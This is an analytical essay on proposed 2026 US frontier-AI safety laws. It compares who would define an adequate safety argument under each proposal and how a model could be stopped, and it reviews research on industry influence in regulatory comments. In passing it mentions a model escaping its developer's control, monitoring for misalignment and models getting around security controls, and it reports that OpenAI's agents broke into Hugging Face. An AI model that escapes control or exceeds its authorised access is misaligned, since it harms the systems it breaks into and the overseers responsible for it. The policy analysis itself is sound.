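Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes when the government could block a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would first have to persuade a federal court.

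According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case in court, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The judge would settle every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

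Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays on sale if the evidence is unclear, which is nearly the reverse of the burden of proof that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024. The government would also be slow to gather evidence. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took eleven weeks, and a department trying to show that a danger is imminent would rarely have that long.

#### The evaluators

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. They would need no licence and could certify themselves. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, expected auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

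The rule about fees would not prevent this, because a company that dislikes a strict evaluator can pay in full and hire another next year. Illinois has a similar weakness, but its auditors must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. The FRONTIER Act's licences would also set a minimum standard for methods.

#### State law and later changes

Anthropic's draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois acts. It would leave child safety and civil rights laws in place. The FRONTIER Act does much the same, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than under existing law.

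Hashim also complained that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or say what counts as a safe model. With state laws set aside, only Congress could tighten the rules. In 2024 Anthropic had objected that prescriptive rules could lock the industry into poor practices. Its own draft avoided that danger, but under it no regulator could have required better practices once they existed.

In practice, developers and the evaluators they hired would decide what counts as an adequate safety argument under this bill, unless a danger became bad enough for a judge to take over.

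The text did more than serve the company's interests. Hashim, who was harsh about it overall, thought it better than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security, failures to contain a model and the risks of automated AI research. The text's thresholds for harm also came from existing Californian law.

#### Anthropic's answer

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days that the draft put ideas from the company's published policy framework into legal language for a few congressional offices, and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement and answers it point by point.

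He made his biggest concession on state law, saying the company would rewrite the clause to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended federal rules on disclosure and incident reporting, and noted that federal law also overrides state law on nuclear safety.

He compared the court procedure for blocking to emergency action on workplace safety and argued that such a large power needs protection against abuse. But he accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. He also thought it was probably time to revisit the harm thresholds.

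Mowshowitz replied that ordinary workplace dangers can be weighed against benefits, whereas some mistakes with AI cannot be undone, so officials should be able to stop a model first and defend the decision later. He noted that even workplace safety law lets officials get a temporary court order without warning the employer. He took the risk of abuse seriously, and wrote that the government's improvised action against Anthropic's Fable 5 model had already damaged trust in American technology. He saw this as a reason for a formal power that companies could quickly challenge, which is roughly what the FRONTIER Act provides.

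In December, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), Amodei went further and admitted that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a complete bill and that its clause on state law was too broad. He denied that the company had given up on stricter regulation. Public criticism evidently influenced Anthropic, but the public saw the draft only because somebody leaked it.

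### OpenAI's request, the Senate draft and Amodei's proposals

On 9 September 2026, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety rules that depend on what a model can do, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Stanciuc (2026) lists the company's requests in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*: common protocols for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports, monitoring for misalignment, prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and alignment evaluations that a model must pass before release.

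That last item went well beyond OpenAI's June blueprint, which would have had CAISI test models but given it no power to hold one back. The Institute for Security and Technology had criticised the blueprint for presenting a sequence of steps as a list of obligations and omitting steps on which evaluations and audits depended. The September request has a similar gap, because a test that a model must pass needs a pass mark and the list does not specify who would choose it.

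Days later, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report on a bill that the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some models without suing first, and a developer that objected would have to challenge the decision in court. The negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

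Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026) relays a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. This is a second-hand headline and does not specify which terms Anthropic disliked. If the report is right, one developer's objections were enough to delay a bill that senators from both parties had nearly finished.

In November, Amodei took a stricter position than his company's draft. 凤凰网 lists five measures: internal risk assessments, compulsory tests and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, a waiting period to slow the use of AI to build better AI, and a way to delay or block models that pose major safety risks. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Federal rules would mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. He left room for disagreement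 about how to carry this out, including, it seems, who would judge whether a risk assessment was adequate. Evaluators with employees' access would at least see the evidence that companies now redact.

| Proposal | Who would define an adequate safety argument | How a model could be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Congress sets a general test, a Commerce official sets minimum requirements, and licensed verifiers choose methods | Commerce suspends it, then defends the order if challenged |
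| OpenAI's request (September) | Not settled | It fails an alignment evaluation before release |
| Senate draft (September) | Not settled; negotiators disagreed about who would run the tests | The government blocks it, and the company can sue |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Developers and the evaluators they hire | Commerce persuades a federal court |
| Amodei's proposals (November) | Not settled | Rules allow a delay or block when the risk is major |

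### Why companies now ask for binding rules

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and Anthropic objected to penalties imposed before any harm had occurred. By late 2026 OpenAI wanted compulsory tests before release, and Amodei wanted compulsory audits and a power to block. Several explanations fit this change, and more than one could be true.

The danger may simply have become clearer. Bullock dates a marked shift in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented cyber capabilities. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, after the company's mild June blueprint and before its stricter September request. The order of events supports this explanation, but the break-in also put OpenAI under political pressure to look responsible.

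A single federal law would also spare companies from following many state ones. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, describes "reverse federalism", in which states agree on similar rules that Congress can later adopt. OpenAI backed four more California bills in September and had pushed to toughen SB 53, which it originally opposed. It therefore probably wants more than to escape state regulation, and may be trying to make the eventual national standard resemble the state laws it can already meet.

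Critics suspect plain self-interest. Stanciuc noted that a company asking for regulation usually has a particular kind in mind. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, thought Anthropic was trying to write its own laws and called the bill "a bad joke". Hashim read the draft as the work of a company that had been a target of the executive branch and wanted protection from it. A wish for protection explains the strict court test better than a wish to burden competitors does, since a high bar for blocking protects every developer equally.

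Anthropic says it dropped its unilateral commitments in February because a company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors, and that a law binding everyone would remove this problem. This is a respectable argument for regulation, and if it is the company's reason, we should expect it to support rules that burden it. Amodei's waiting period would burden the company, but the October draft mostly did not.

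Developers also do not act as a bloc. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with other big technology firms over a Massachusetts proposal to have independent evaluators assess catastrophic risks every four months. Legislators can use such disagreements to tell which objections concern workability and which reflect one company's position.

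### What is known about industry influence

Regulators usually publish a draft rule and invite comments, which gives researchers a record to study. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the evidence each comment cited, checked the method against documents they had annotated by hand, and compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

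For comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. These results did not fit earlier writers' warnings about "information capture", in which companies gain control over rules by burying officials in technical material. Contrary to their expectations, Tran and colleagues also found that businesses did not cite their own work more often than others did. But when businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

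Tran and colleagues concluded that there is little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators. But the study did not measure companies' large advantages in lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress, or whether the comments changed any rule. Counting citations may also miss what gives a developer its influence, because a company that describes an unpublished test of its own model has nothing to cite. Businesses may rely on assertion and their own authority, as the researchers suggest, and they have considerable authority on this subject.

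Earlier research on other industries is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Yackee and others that found well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. But Love's analysis of 854 federal rules found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Officials often answer comments to make a rule easier to defend in court. Carpenter, whom Tran and colleagues also cite, warns that a rule can match what one group wanted even if that group hasn't captured the regulator.

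Anthropic, by contrast, shared its draft privately with a few congressional offices, so universities and rival developers had no docket in which to respond. The FRONTIER Act would give outsiders that chance by using notice-and-comment procedures for its framework requirements and its rules for verifiers. The new Under Secretary would have about six months to write both, less time than the European drafters had for their Code, and would need to hire staff during that period. Outside researchers could submit their own drafts, but developers would already have frameworks they had been revising since 2023.
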